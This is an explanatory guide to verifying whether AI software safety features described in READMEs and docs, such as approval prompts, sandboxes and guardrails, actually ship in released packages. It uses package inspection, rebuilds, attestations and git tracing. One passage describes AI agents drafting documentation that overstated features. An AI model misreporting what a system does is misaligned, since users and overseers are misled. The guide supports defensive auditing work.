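# Checking AI Safety Feature Claims Against What Is Actually Released

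## Safety claims and the software they describe

Makers of AI software describe its safety features in a README (the text file that serves as a project's front page), a documentation site, release notes or a sales page. A safety feature is any part of the product meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a content filter, a sandbox that limits what a program can access, or a prompt for a person's approval before the program acts. Users run a particular release with particular settings, and that release may lack a feature the text describes, or include it but have it turned off. Checking a safety claim therefore means finding out what the exact software a user receives contains and does.

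A README can accurately describe the code in its repository but not the version a user has installed. Suppose a firm publishes Mailhand, an AI agent that answers email and, according to its README, asks for approval before sending anything. Relying on this, a user installs version 1.4.0 and tells the agent to clear the inbox. An hour later, the user finds that it has sent eleven replies without asking. Version 1.4.0 has no code for requesting approval. Nobody lied, because a developer wrote the approval prompt and the README line together, nine days after 1.4.0 came out, and both are waiting for release in 1.5.0.

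A similar mismatch has been found in real software. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI agents find and call outside tools. According to one description, the user had to approve each order explicitly before the tool submitted it to the MAX exchange, but the code submitted the order directly. The source code itself had no approval prompt, so waiting for the next release would not have helped.

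### From plan to running service

A feature begins as a plan, perhaps on a roadmap or in the project's public task list. Its documentation may come before the code, with it, or long after. What readers learn about the feature also depends on which version of the documentation they open. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, keeps a "latest" version that follows the main line of development and a "stable" version that follows the newest release. According to Read the Docs' *Versions*, visitors to a site's front address see "latest" unless the project chooses otherwise, and a banner can warn that some of the features on the page may not be available yet. The names don't make the difference very clear, since Fedora uses "latest" for its most recent release, as unman (2025) pointed out to fellow Qubes OS users in *More intuitive branch names for documentation versions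 on Read the Docs?*.

Developers save their code as commits. A commit is a snapshot of the project's source files with an author, a date and an identifier. The identifier is a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash, so two people with the same hash can assume they have the same data. The repository head is the newest commit on the main branch, where developers collect finished work, and on a busy project it changes many times a day.

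A release tag is a label, such as v1.4.0, that a maintainer gives to one commit. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines a release as "a snapshot of a Project at a particular point in time", marked by a version identifier.

Most users never look at the tag. They install a package from a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A Python release on PyPI often consists of two files. The source distribution, or sdist, contains source files that must be built before installation. The wheel is already built, so installing it only means moving its files to the right place. The PyPI page for llmsafe, a Python package, lists the hash of the source distribution for version 0.2.1, along with the commit behind it and the tag v0.2.1. Some packages have no such record, and a checker may then have to rebuild the package from source and compare the result with the released version.

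Developers can also leave files out of a package on purpose. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its user's machine, and it has an optional sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a page that ships inside the npm package, says that three helper scripts for setting up the sandbox exist only in the source repository. People who installed from npm can still set up the sandbox by typing commands instead, but anyone who read the repository and assumed that the package matched it would look for files that aren't there.

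Package registries also keep their own copy of a project's README. npm's *About package README files* explains that the text on a package's page changes only when the maintainer publishes a new version. The registry's README can therefore differ from the one in the repository, and it is usually the better guide to what the package contains.

After installation, the software is on the user's disk with its default settings. The last stage is the running service, where someone operates the software for themselves or for others. Operators can change settings, stay on an old version or put extra filters in front of the software. With a hosted product, the user may receive no package at all. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of a model, as a feature in beta in May 2026. Each customer's account administrators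 controlled access to it, so two customers could have had different protection at the same time.

### Five questions

A claim like Mailhand's raises five questions, and they make most sense in this order:

1. Does the documentation describe the feature?
2. Does the source code contain it?
3. Does the release contain it?
4. Is it on by default?
5. Does it work?

For Mailhand 1.4.0, the answer is yes to the first two questions and no to the third. For the trading tool, the answer is already no at the second. In well-run projects, a yes to one question is often followed by a yes to the next, but there are enough counterexamples that assuming this is a bad habit.

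The clearest example of a gap between source and release comes from outside AI. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* how a change at YouTube in February 2023 broke youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. The developers fixed the fault on the main branch the next day but published no new stable release. The README still directed users to the update command, which reported that the broken build from December 2021 was up to date. Over the next three and a half months, users opened 670 issues, 518 of them about the fault the developers had already fixed. Users noticed the broken downloader at once, but a missing safety check causes no such obvious failure, so an unreleased fix for one could go unnoticed for much longer.

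Software that supports sandboxing does not necessarily run in a sandbox. The OpenClaw release supports sandboxing, but OpenClaw's own page states that it is off by default. A reader could still get the wrong idea from the sample settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration*, which turn the sandbox on for every session except the main one, although a comment on the same line gives "off" as the default. If a user installs OpenClaw and changes nothing, no sessions run in a sandbox. Docker's documentation says that the sandbox option in its Docker Agent also defaults to false. There can be good reasons for leaving sandboxing off by default, since both sandboxes need other software in place before they run.

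A safety feature can also be installed and enabled but still fail to do anything useful. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks around language models. Its *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list a fix to content-safety checks that had treated an unreadable response as a pass. Another fix is to a part of the server that had silently returned a pass when the checks a user requested could not run on the messages supplied. Confirming that the checks were installed and enabled would not have revealed either problem, and the results would have shown passes.

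Software can have a safety feature even if its documentation doesn't mention it. In *READU*, Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026) ran an automated detector over 6,000 recent commits in six popular projects, including AutoGPT and Ollama, and confirmed 244 errors in READMEs and similar files. In 48 of them, the documentation omitted something newly added to the code.

### Making a claim checkable

Many claims, as worded, can't be checked with the five questions because they don't identify anything to look for. A typical example is "Protects against prompt injection." Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the model then follows. It is unclear from the claim which product and version it covers, how the protection works, and whether it stops every attack, most attacks, or only those the developer tested.

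For the imaginary email agent, a checkable version might run like this:

Mailhand 1.5.0, installed from PyPI and run with its default settings, scans the body of each incoming email before the model reads it. If the body contains any string from the project's published list of 40 injection attempts, Mailhand withholds the email from the model and logs a warning.

If this claim is false, someone could show that in an afternoon. The product and version identify one package, and the configuration fixes the state in which to test it. The feature name gives a reader of the code something to search for, and the expected behaviour gives a tester something to check. The new claim also covers far less than the old one, since it leaves out attachments, calendar invitations and any attack beyond the forty it covers. These gaps already existed, but the shorter wording obscured them.

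A claim that software has a safety feature should also specify where in the software the feature works. In *Where can Guardrails actually be used?*, an issue in the tracker for Drupal's AI module, a user named mike asked the maintainers where guardrails could be used in version 1.4.0. The user could test them in one of the module's chat tools, believed that they did not yet cover its assistants or agents, and had seen that another component would get them in 2.0. Stating that version 1.4.0 has guardrails would be accurate but would leave most of the user's question unanswered.

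Some makers already publish claims that are nearly checkable. According to the PyPI page for xaidr, a package that screens the actions of AI agents, the package catches 167 of the 186 shell attacks (harmful commands to the operating system) that its makers intend it to catch, with no configuration. That is much better than "protects against", but the makers chose the list of attacks, so the figure gives a buyer little information about other attacks.

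Safety benchmarks, like sales pages, are often vague. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 85% do not state verifiable requirements. A broad claim is still useful as a heading, provided that someone supplies the specific claims under it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which deals with formal arguments that a system is safe enough for a given purpose, treats a claim such as "acceptably safe for document summarisation" as a placeholder for more specific claims.

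### Why descriptions and software part ways

Most mismatches have mundane causes. Code and its documentation are kept in separate files, and developers can test a function they change but seldom have a test for the paragraph that describes it, so the text goes out of date. Of the 244 errors that Baek and colleagues confirmed, 81 involved documentation that no longer matched the implementation. One README described an image generator as using a fixed 30 steps, when the code's default was 9. A single detector found these errors, so the true number is probably higher, but few of the published examples concern safety.

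Copied numbers can become outdated when the original changes. When the Linux project raised the required Rust version from 1.78.0 to 1.85.0 on its English requirements page, the Italian translation still listed the old version. A count of safety rules pasted from a README into a slide deck is even less likely to be updated, and some counts are inflated from the start.

Some documentation uses the present tense for planned features that don't exist yet. The data-validation library rowguard has a *Supported vs planned* page that separates shipped features from planned ones and warns that the project's design documents sometimes do this. Few projects give such a warning. Shi and colleagues found a mismatch between description and code in 1,907 of the 19,200 tools they collected, and the most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code provides. They suggest that many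 of these descriptions advertise intended or aspirational capabilities. That seems likely, but they inferred it from the text and code without asking the developers.

Language models that draft documentation can make the same mistake. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that had to write about their own system. The fact-checking agent rejected six drafts in a row. The drafts mixed working features with merely possible ones, and in one case presented something that had happened once as routine.

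Commercial pressure favours overstating safety features. Buyers read the README before installing, few open the package afterwards, and a longer list of protections looks better than a short one. With MCP tools, the reader is often a language model that picks tools by their descriptions, so an inflated description can be enough to get a tool chosen. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that the security practices around general-purpose AI have made safety claims acceptable in ways that the underlying tools can't guarantee, partly to support commercial development. Their paper is a critique of the industry and doesn't measure how often claims are overstated. There is also little checking to counter this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically tested whether their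 documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

An outdated claim and a dishonest one look the same from the outside. A checker who finds that Mailhand 1.4.0 has no approval prompt can report that with confidence, but does not yet know why the claim that it has one is wrong.

### What documentation is good for

Documentation is still useful because it states intent, which gives people something to check the software against. Mailhand's missing approval prompt is a defect because one was promised; otherwise, it would be a design choice that a user might dislike. Good documentation can also be the quickest way to learn unflattering facts about a product. OpenClaw's own page disclosed the disabled sandbox and the missing scripts, and it warns that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

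Reading the manuals of six agent frameworks also takes far less work than installing and testing all six. Arcjet's *Agent framework security* compares where six frameworks allow a tool call to be blocked, and it cites public documentation for the frameworks' details. Arcjet also sells a product that plugs into all six, and recommends choosing a framework partly by how well that product can cover it. The page clearly identifies its publisher, and readers can use it as a guide to what to test.

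Sometimes little evidence is available beyond the documentation. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026), a study of 70 agent projects, relied mainly on source code and used public technical documents to fill gaps where the full source was not visible. Leaving those projects out would have biased the comparison towards open code. The problem is worse for models that nobody outside the company can download, since customers can read the maker's description and test the service from outside but cannot inspect the software itself.

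## Obtaining a released package and tracing it to its source code

Anyone can check whether Mailhand 1.4.0 contains an approval prompt by inspecting the package file, without asking the developers or running the program. For most packages this takes a few minutes. Tracing the file to the exact source code it was built from takes longer, and people outside the project often can't do it completely.

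### Downloading without installing

The check starts with an exact version number, because "the latest version" may be a different file next month. It is also safer to inspect the package without installing it, since some packages run code during installation and some releases are malicious. For example, Guardrails AI, which publishes a Python package of guardrails for language models, warned that version 0.10.1 on PyPI was malicious and that anyone who had installed it should treat the machine as potentially compromised. The v0.10.0 tag in the project's repository was clean, so reading the source at that tag would not have revealed the problem.

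Python's standard installer, pip, has a download command that fetches the same files as an installation would but only saves them in a folder. With a real package's name in place of Mailhand's, these commands download a wheel, print its hash, list its files and unpack it:

```
python3 -m pip download --no-deps --only-binary=:all: --dest shipped mailhand==1.4.0
python3 -m pip hash shipped/mailhand-1.4.0-py3-none-any.whl
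python3 -m zipfile -l shipped/mailhand-1.4.0-py3-none-any.whl
python3 -m zipfile -e shipped/mailhand-1.4.0-py3-none-any.whl unpacked
```

The option `--only-binary=:all:` makes pip download a wheel and refuse a source distribution. This is safer because pip may run a source distribution's build code just to read its metadata. Adding `--no-deps` leaves out Mailhand's dependencies. If the approval prompt is in one of them, the reviewer also has to download that package, in the version a user would get.

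For npm, the equivalent commands are:

```
mkdir -p shipped unpacked
npm pack mailhand@1.4.0 --ignore-scripts --pack-destination shipped
openssl dgst -sha256 shipped/mailhand-1.4.0.tgz
tar -tzf shipped/mailhand-1.4.0.tgz
tar -xzf shipped/mailhand-1.4.0.tgz -C unpacked
```

The package name in the second line is essential because, according to npm's manual, `npm pack` without one packs the current folder. A reviewer who omits the name while working in a copy of the repository will build a new package from the source and compare it with that same source, so a match is not evidence about the released package.

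One version can have several wheels, because packages with compiled parts usually need a separate one for each operating system and Python version. ONNX, which maintains a common file format for machine-learning models, has a wheel for version 1.20.1 that works only on 64-bit Windows with one build of Python 3.13. By default, pip picks the wheel that suits the reviewer's computer, though the reviewer can request a different one with options such as `--platform`. A finding should therefore include the wheel's filename and hash along with the version.

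The hash is also useful if a problem with a release is discovered later. *Security Update* (2026), from LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call models from many providers, reported that two compromised versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. Three days later the project published SHA-256 hashes for the releases it had audited, so anyone who had kept a hash could compare it. People who used the project's official Docker image instead of installing LiteLLM from PyPI were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not rely on the compromised packages.

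### Comparing the package with the repository

A package's registry page usually links to a source repository. Maintainers supply the link, and some get it wrong. *PYRADAR* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found 3,212 PyPI packages whose stated repository was a sample project for teaching people to make packages. Presumably their developers had copied the sample and never changed the link. The existing tools tested in the paper found a repository link for at most 70.5% of PyPI releases.

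Once the reviewer has a plausible repository, the comparison takes four commands:

```
git clone --recurse-submodules REPOSITORY source
git -C source checkout --recurse-submodules v1.4.0
git -C source rev-parse HEAD
diff -rq unpacked source/src
```

The second command selects the source at the release tag, since comparing against the main branch would mix in features that developers added after the release. The third prints the identifier of the tagged commit, which is worth recording because maintainers can move or delete tags. The last lists files that exist on only one side and files whose contents differ. Folder names vary between projects, but for an npm package the comparison is usually between `unpacked/package` and the repository folder that contains `package.json`.

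Some projects have no tag to check out. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) tried to trace 33,895 updates of heavily downloaded packages in four registries but could not trace 17.0% of them because the repository had no tag for a release.

The comparison can turn up phantom files, which are in the package but not in the repository. Among the updates that Imtiaz and Williams could analyse, 34.7% on npm and 34.3% on PyPI had at least one. Most of these files had an innocent explanation. Many npm developers write in TypeScript, which a build tool translates into JavaScript before publication, and 89.4% of the phantom files on npm were JavaScript files of the kind that build tools produce. On PyPI, 46.1% of the phantom files were machine-generated header files for C and C++, and 7.4% were compiled binaries. Others seem to have got in by accident, such as the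 `.DS_Store` files that macOS leaves in folders.

A file can also exist in both the package and the repository but have different contents. Imtiaz and Williams use the term phantom lines for changes that appear in the package's version of a file but not in the repository's. These were usually small, with a median of two added lines, and on PyPI about half the affected updates had them in `_version.py`, where build tools write the version number. A reviewer can safely spend little time on that file, but an unexplained line in the code that decides whether an email needs approval deserves much more.

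A large number of phantom Python files suggests that the reviewer has the wrong repository. Gao and colleagues compared 14,375 packages with their correct repositories and 2,064 with incorrect ones. With the correct repository, 75.3% of packages had no phantom Python files, while 96.2% of the mismatched packages had at least one. Their test was more lenient than the `diff` command above because it searched the repository's whole history for a file with the same contents. A file from an older commit would pass their test but fail a comparison with the release tag.

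False alarms can also come from submodules, which are repositories included inside other repositories. An earlier tool that ignored submodules reported 15,581 phantom files in the scientific library SciPy. When Gao and colleagues included the submodules, they found none. The commands above use the `--recurse-submodules` option to avoid these false alarms.

Even a harmless phantom file can make review harder. If Mailhand were written in TypeScript, its approval code might reach users only as generated JavaScript, perhaps compressed so that it is hard to read. The reviewer could search that JavaScript for signs of the feature but couldn't compare it line by line with the source.

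### Rebuilding a package

When reading won't settle the matter, a reviewer can repeat the build. This means taking the source at the release commit, running the project's build tools on it and comparing the new package with the published one. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, express the ideal result as:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

A build is reproducible if the maker and the reviewer, starting from the same source, produce files that are identical to the last byte. The reviewer can confirm this by comparing the two files' hashes. If the files differ, either the sources were different or something happened in only one of the builds.

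Unfortunately, that "something" is usually dull. Archives store the time at which each file was written. Two computers may add the same files in a different order, and a newer build tool may write its own version number into the package. None of this affects what the software does, but each changes the hash. Dietrich and White therefore also use a weaker condition:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) ≃ build₂(src₂)

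The symbol ≃ means that the packages are equivalent, so any differences between them have no effect on behaviour. No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same way. Tools get around this by normalising both packages, which means removing differences already known to be harmless, and then checking whether the results are identical:

pck₁ ≃ pck₂ ⇔ norm(pck₁) = norm(pck₂)

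The function norm has to be cautious, because removing a difference that matters is more dangerous than leaving one that doesn't. If two packages that behave alike still look different afterwards, a person can examine them.

Dietrich and White tested how often this works on PyPI. They began with 12,180 recent releases of 2,447 popular packages and excluded those with compiled parts, which left 10,449 pure Python releases. They tried to rebuild each one with two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. The run took about 24 days.

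| Result | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt, out of 10,449 | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Rebuilds with matching Python source | 5,960 (83.9%) | 5,541 (93.8%) |
| Rebuilds with a byte-identical wheel | 1,092 (15.4%) | 1,131 (19.1%) |
| Source-matched rebuilds with an equivalent wheel | 3,588 (60.2%) | 4,374 (78.9%) |

For the second row, they compared the Python files in each published wheel with the source the tool had chosen, ignoring comments and formatting. Most rebuilds passed, but fewer than one in five produced an identical wheel. An organisation that investigated every release without an identical rebuild would be investigating most releases, and its engineers would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

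The last row comes from daleq4py, the paper's own normalising tool. Most of the variation in the study was in metadata. Every wheel contains a `WHEEL` file, which gives the name and version of the tool that built it, and a `RECORD` file, which lists the hashes of the other files. Changing a single character in any of those files therefore changes `RECORD` too. daleq4py ignores `RECORD` because it computes the hashes itself, and it ignores the build tool's name if the tool is on a trusted list. It also ignores comments and layout in Python code. In other text files it ignores only differences in line endings, so it would still detect a change to the wording of safety instructions that an AI package kept in a text file for its model.

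The percentages in the last two rows have different denominators, which makes the improvement look a little larger than it was. daleq4py established equivalence for 50.5% of all rebuilds with macaron and 74.0% with oss-rebuild. As a share of the 10,449 releases, the figures are 34.3% and 41.9%. That is still several times better than comparing hashes. The authors checked by hand, but did not formally prove, that their rules remove only harmless differences. They expect further rules to recover more matches.

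The failures in the first row may matter more to a reviewer. Macaron most often failed to rebuild a release because it could not identify the source repository (41.9% of its failures). With oss-rebuild, 29.0% of failures happened while the tool was selecting a published wheel to compare against, and another 24.6% while it was looking for the repository or commit. In many of these cases, there was no source to build.

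### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source commit and build process produced a package, so a reviewer should not have to guess. To create one, the maintainer has an online build service, such as GitHub Actions, build and publish the package. The service confirms the identity of the repository and workflow, and a certificate authority run by the Sigstore project issues a certificate tying that identity to a short-lived signing key. The workflow signs the package's hash with that key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone can later check that the file has the signed hash and that the signature came from the expected repository.

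ONNX gives its users a command for doing this. Adapted for Mailhand, it would be:

```
python3 -m pip install pypi-attestations
pypi-attestations verify pypi --repository REPOSITORY pypi:mailhand-1.4.0-py3-none-any.whl
```

On npm, a package with provenance has a green check mark beside its version number. npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains that the details behind the mark link to the source commit, the build file and the entry in the public log. The command `npm audit signatures` checks the signatures, but it works only after the user has installed the packages, so a cautious reviewer would run it in a disposable virtual machine. The sample output in npm's *Generating provenance statements* reports 1,267 packages with verified registry signatures and only 74 with verified attestations. A registry signature helps show that nobody altered the file after npm received it, but it contains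 no information about the source.

According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, a valid attestation shows "where a PyPI package came from, but not whether you should trust it". If Mailhand 1.4.0 had one, it would confirm that the file came from Mailhand's repository through Mailhand's release workflow, but the approval prompt would still be missing.

A package with a valid attestation can still be malicious. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files on npm, all with valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers ran their own code inside the project's real release process, so the provenance records listed the correct repository and workflow. SLSA is a set of security standards for software builds, and its maintainers argue that a build service with stricter isolation would have blocked this attack. They also recommend independent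 rebuilds in addition to provenance. A rebuild on separate machines doesn't use the compromised build environment, so comparing the result with the published package can expose tampering.

The commit in an attestation can be the wrong one even without an attack. Dietrich and White found this with freezegun, a Python library for faking the date and time in tests. Macaron and oss-rebuild agreed on the repository for version 1.5.2 but chose different commits. Oss-rebuild chose the commit tagged 1.5.2, while macaron took the commit from the attestation, which had started the release workflow. The project changed its version number to 1.5.2 in a later commit, so the source at the attested commit still declared version 1.5.1, and macaron built a wheel for 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2.

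Macaron's developers have since fixed the problem. When tracing a package by hand, it helps to open the source at the attested commit and check that the version number matches the release. If it doesn't, the tag may be a better guide to the source than the attested commit, and the workflow file should show what happened between the commit and the tag.

### Why so many packages resist tracing

Freezegun was not an isolated case. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, examined 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm, the Rust registry Crates.io and the Ruby registry RubyGems. They describe builds in all four as decentralised. PyPI and npm, for example, accept finished files that maintainers have built wherever they like, so anyone who wants to repeat a build has to piece together the commit, tools and instructions from public information. Debian, a version of Linux,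 by contrast builds its packages on its own machines and records how it built them.

The paper presents a program that does this automatically. It looks for the source commit, rebuilds the package with the registry's standard commands and grades the result. The rebuilt package passes at the first level if it is byte-identical to the published one. The second level requires the same files with the same contents, but allows differences in archive details such as timestamps. The third also allows differences in a fixed list of files and fields that don't affect how the code runs. The paper defines a fourth level, for code that differs but behaves the same, but does not attempt to test it.

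For packages without provenance, the program completed a rebuild and comparison for only 50.9% on npm and 49.1% on PyPI. Of those, 52.9% on npm and 64.6% on PyPI passed at one of the three levels, or roughly 27% and 32% of all the packages sampled. On Crates.io, a much higher 87.4% of completed rebuilds passed, partly because Rust packages usually record their source commit.

Random variation in the build was a minor part of the problem. When the program built the same package twice, at least 93.0% of the pairs were byte-identical in every registry. *SoK* (Pohl, Novák and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on reproducible packages, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Only 12.2% of Python packages came out identical when researchers varied conditions such as the system clock, but this rose to 98% once they had fixed the timestamps and file permissions. Making one's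 own builds identical is fairly easy, but it is much harder to match a file that someone else built earlier with unrecorded tool versions.

Packages with provenance attestations did better, mostly because of how their projects build and release software. On npm, tracing completed more often for packages with attestations (72.4%), and they passed more often when it did (73.2%). Because these projects might also be tidier in other ways, Solarin and colleagues traced the same packages again without using the attestations. Using the recorded commit raised the share of packages that passed by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages have an attestation, depending on the registry.

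The study then investigated 134 packages that had not matched exactly and identified 185 causes. Different versions of build tools or dependencies accounted for 47, the largest group. In 38 cases the release workflow had modified the source before building, and in 28 it had generated files that the standard build commands do not produce. Another 11 were source revision mismatches, in which the rebuild had used a different commit from the one behind the published package. These often arose as freezegun's had, because an automated workflow updated the version number, committed the change and then published. In one Rust package, the release tag pointed to one commit and the publishing record to another.

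Many differences come from the release workflow, but rerunning that workflow rarely helped when Solarin and colleagues tried it on 105 packages from Crates.io and 105 from npm. They used a program that runs GitHub workflows on a local machine, and it improved the result for one Rust package and four npm packages. The Rust package went from a mismatch to a byte-identical copy because its workflow specified the correct version of a tool, where the researchers' program had used the wrong one. The four npm packages had previously failed to build and now built, but still did not match the released packages. Among packages that had been easy to reproduce by the ordinary method, about nine in ten failed to build at all when the workflow was rerun.

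These success rates depend heavily on the tool. On a separate set of 600 popular packages, the paper's program verified 55% and oss-rebuild verified 26%, and each verified some packages that the other could not. A failure to match is therefore most likely due to a limitation of the tool or missing build information, and a reviewer who reported it as a sign of tampering would usually be wrong.

### What a safety reviewer needs

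To answer the third of the five questions, whether the release contains the feature, a reviewer needs the shipped file and its hash. If neither the unpacked Mailhand 1.4.0 nor the packages it depends on contain code for requesting approval, the claim is false for that version, and the reviewer can say so without finding the right commit or rebuilding anything. The main exception is a program that downloads more code after installation, because the reviewer would have to obtain that code separately.

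Tracing the package to its source is worthwhile when the reviewer wants to rely on something in the repository. The reviewer may need to read the source because the shipped code is compiled or too compressed to read, or may want to show that an outside firm's audit of the source applies to the version people install. The reviewer may also want to rely on the project's tests, which developers often leave out of the package. Passing tests are evidence about a release only if the release contains the code they tested.

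Even then, the reviewer often doesn't need a complete match. Suppose Mailhand 1.5.0 has its approval prompt in `approval.py`, and this file is identical in the wheel and at the release tag. The reviewer's findings from reading the file in the repository then apply to the shipped copy, even if the wheel as a whole fails a byte-for-byte comparison. The reviewer should also compare the files that call `approval.py` and those that hold its settings, because the prompt has no effect if the released program never calls it.

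Many AI packages have compiled parts, and a safety feature in one of those parts is harder to trace to its source code. Dietrich and White left out releases with compiled parts because they are difficult to reproduce, and Solarin and colleagues found that such packages verified far less often on PyPI. If the maker doesn't publish enough to repeat the build, the reviewer will probably have to rely on testing what the feature does.

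In any of these cases, the notes should give the package's version, filename and hash, the repository and commit, how the reviewer chose that commit, and any differences that remain unexplained. With those details and the commands, someone else can repeat the check by hand or script it. Instead of "We checked the source", which is too vague for another person to confirm or correct, the notes might read "Version 1.4.0, wheel with this hash, compared with the commit tagged v1.4.0, one generated file not in the repository".

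## Safety features present in the repository but missing from the release

A branch-release gap is a difference between the features in a project's repository and those in its current release. For example, Mailhand's approval prompt is in the repository but not in version 1.4.0. Many of these gaps close when the next version comes out.

### How gaps arise

The simplest cause is that developers merged the feature after the latest release. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) examined 2,001 security advisories about open-source packages and counted the days between the commit that fixed each flaw and the release that included the fix. The same count works for a safety feature. In April 2026, SC Media reported that Anthropic had a more reliable check of user-set restrictions for its coding agent, Claude Code, but had not yet included it in public builds.

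If a project builds its documentation from the main branch, as many "latest" sites do, users can read about a feature before it is released. Changelogs can also describe unreleased code. *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026) reproduces the developers' notes for Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. While preparing version 1.25.0 of the framework for Python, the developers wrote a changelog entry for a fix they had not yet merged and noted that the release had to wait for it. They also deleted an entry for another change that was still open. The next day's release included the fix, but a less careful team could easily have published a changelog describing code that was missing from the release.

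Some code is in the repository at the release tag but never reaches the package. A build flag, which tells the build tools whether to include or activate a piece of code, can cause this. If Mailhand's build script left out `approval.py` unless the developers turned on a flag for business customers, the public package would have no approval prompt, even though anyone reading the source at the tag would find one.

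A feature can also be available but left out of the ordinary installation. Python packages can define extras, which are groups of packages that pip installs only on request. For example, `pip install mailhand` might leave out an attachment scanner that `pip install "mailhand[scan]"` would include. Large projects also often split their code into several packages. According to Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026), the standard command installs the core and the standard integration packages. The repository contains experimental packages called Lab, which the developers left out of the 1.25.0 and 1.26.0 releases.

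Projects that support several programming languages usually have separate code for each, and a feature may exist in only one. *Introducing AgentGuard* (Strathweb, 2026) describes a guardrail library written for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, because .NET developers had mostly had to manage on their own, while Python developers already had NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. Sometimes the .NET version gets a fix first. On 23 October 2026, the .NET version of Agent Framework received a fix that made it respect the approval requirements developers had registered for a function. The Python release notes list a very similar fix a week later.

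Sometimes the older release has the feature and the newer one doesn't. According to Releasebot's notes for .NET version 1.28.0, the built-in server that lets other agents connect to an Agent Framework agent now returns a message when a run is complete, and it does not support cancelling a task. A later release can also narrow a feature without removing it. According to Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code, tool calls made by "mods", some of which Claude writes itself, stopped raising permission prompts even where the user's own rules required one, although rules forbidding a call still worked. A correct review of an earlier version could therefore mislead someone who installed the new one.

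### Finding the first release with a feature

To find out when users first received a feature, a reviewer finds the commit that added it, looks for the first release tag that contains that commit, and then confirms that the feature is in the package. Suppose the code for Mailhand's approval prompt is in a function called `require_approval`. With the repository in the folder `source` and the package in `unpacked`, as before, the commands are:

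```
git -C source fetch --tags
git -C source log --reverse --format='%h %cs %s' -S'require_approval' origin/main
git -C source tag --contains COMMIT --sort=creatordate
grep -rn 'require_approval' unpacked
```

The first command updates the local copy of the repository. The second lists, oldest first, every commit on the main branch that changed how many times the name `require_approval` appears. The oldest commit usually introduced the feature, but it may have added only a comment or a stub (code that has the feature's name but does not implement it), so it is worth opening. The later commits are also worth checking because one of them may have deleted the function.

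The reviewer then replaces `COMMIT` in the third command with the commit's identifier, and the command lists the tags that contain that commit. For Mailhand's approval prompt it prints nothing, because no release contains the commit. Once 1.5.0 is out, it should print `v1.5.0`. It might print a test-version tag such as `v1.5.0rc1` first, but pip normally ignores test versions when a finished release is available, so most users would get the prompt with 1.5.0.

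The last command searches the package itself. If the reviewer unpacks both 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 and finds the function only in 1.5.0, that is good evidence that 1.5.0 was the first release to include it. JavaScript build tools sometimes shorten function names. In that case, it is better to search for text the user would see, such as "Send this email?".

The reviewer can use the same method to find out when a feature was removed. The first release containing the commit that deleted the code is normally the first without the feature.

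### Where the Git commands mislead

The third command checks whether a particular commit is in a release's history, which usually shows whether the release includes the feature.

Maintainers who support an older version sometimes backport a feature, copying it to that version's branch. The copy is a new commit with a different hash. If Mailhand's developers backported the approval prompt to version 1.3.6, a reviewer who looked up the original commit would find only 1.5.0 and wrongly tell users of 1.3.6 that they had no prompt. Replacing `origin/main` with `--all` in the second command extends the search to the other branches, so it would find the copy.

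Squashed commits can cause the same mistake. A developer might write the approval prompt in a dozen commits, which the project then squashes into one when merging the work. The combined commit has a new hash, so a reviewer who copies a hash from the pull request, the page where developers proposed and discussed the change, may find no release at all. Many projects put the pull request's number in the title of the merged commit, so the reviewer can search for that instead:

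```
git -C source log --oneline --grep='(#212)' origin/main
```

The commands can also make a missing feature look released. Before publishing .NET version 1.25.0 of Agent Framework, the developers merged a change meant to give users concise progress reports without the agent's private reasoning, then undid it with a second commit. Releasebot's list of changes for the release includes both commits, so looking up the first would return 1.25.0 even though the change had no effect in that version.

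Agent Framework is also prone to a different error because its Python and .NET code are in one repository. In October 2026, its developers changed the Python code to stop client software from replacing the record of which tool calls a user had approved. Python version 1.22.0 included this protection. The commit also appears in the list of changes for .NET version 1.26.0, but only because the .NET tag covers the whole repository. Agentpedia's guide to Python version 1.12.1 warns readers not to infer anything about .NET from that release's tag for the same reason. A reviewer can restrict the lookup to one language's tags:

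```
git -C source tag --list 'python-*' --contains COMMIT --sort=creatordate
```

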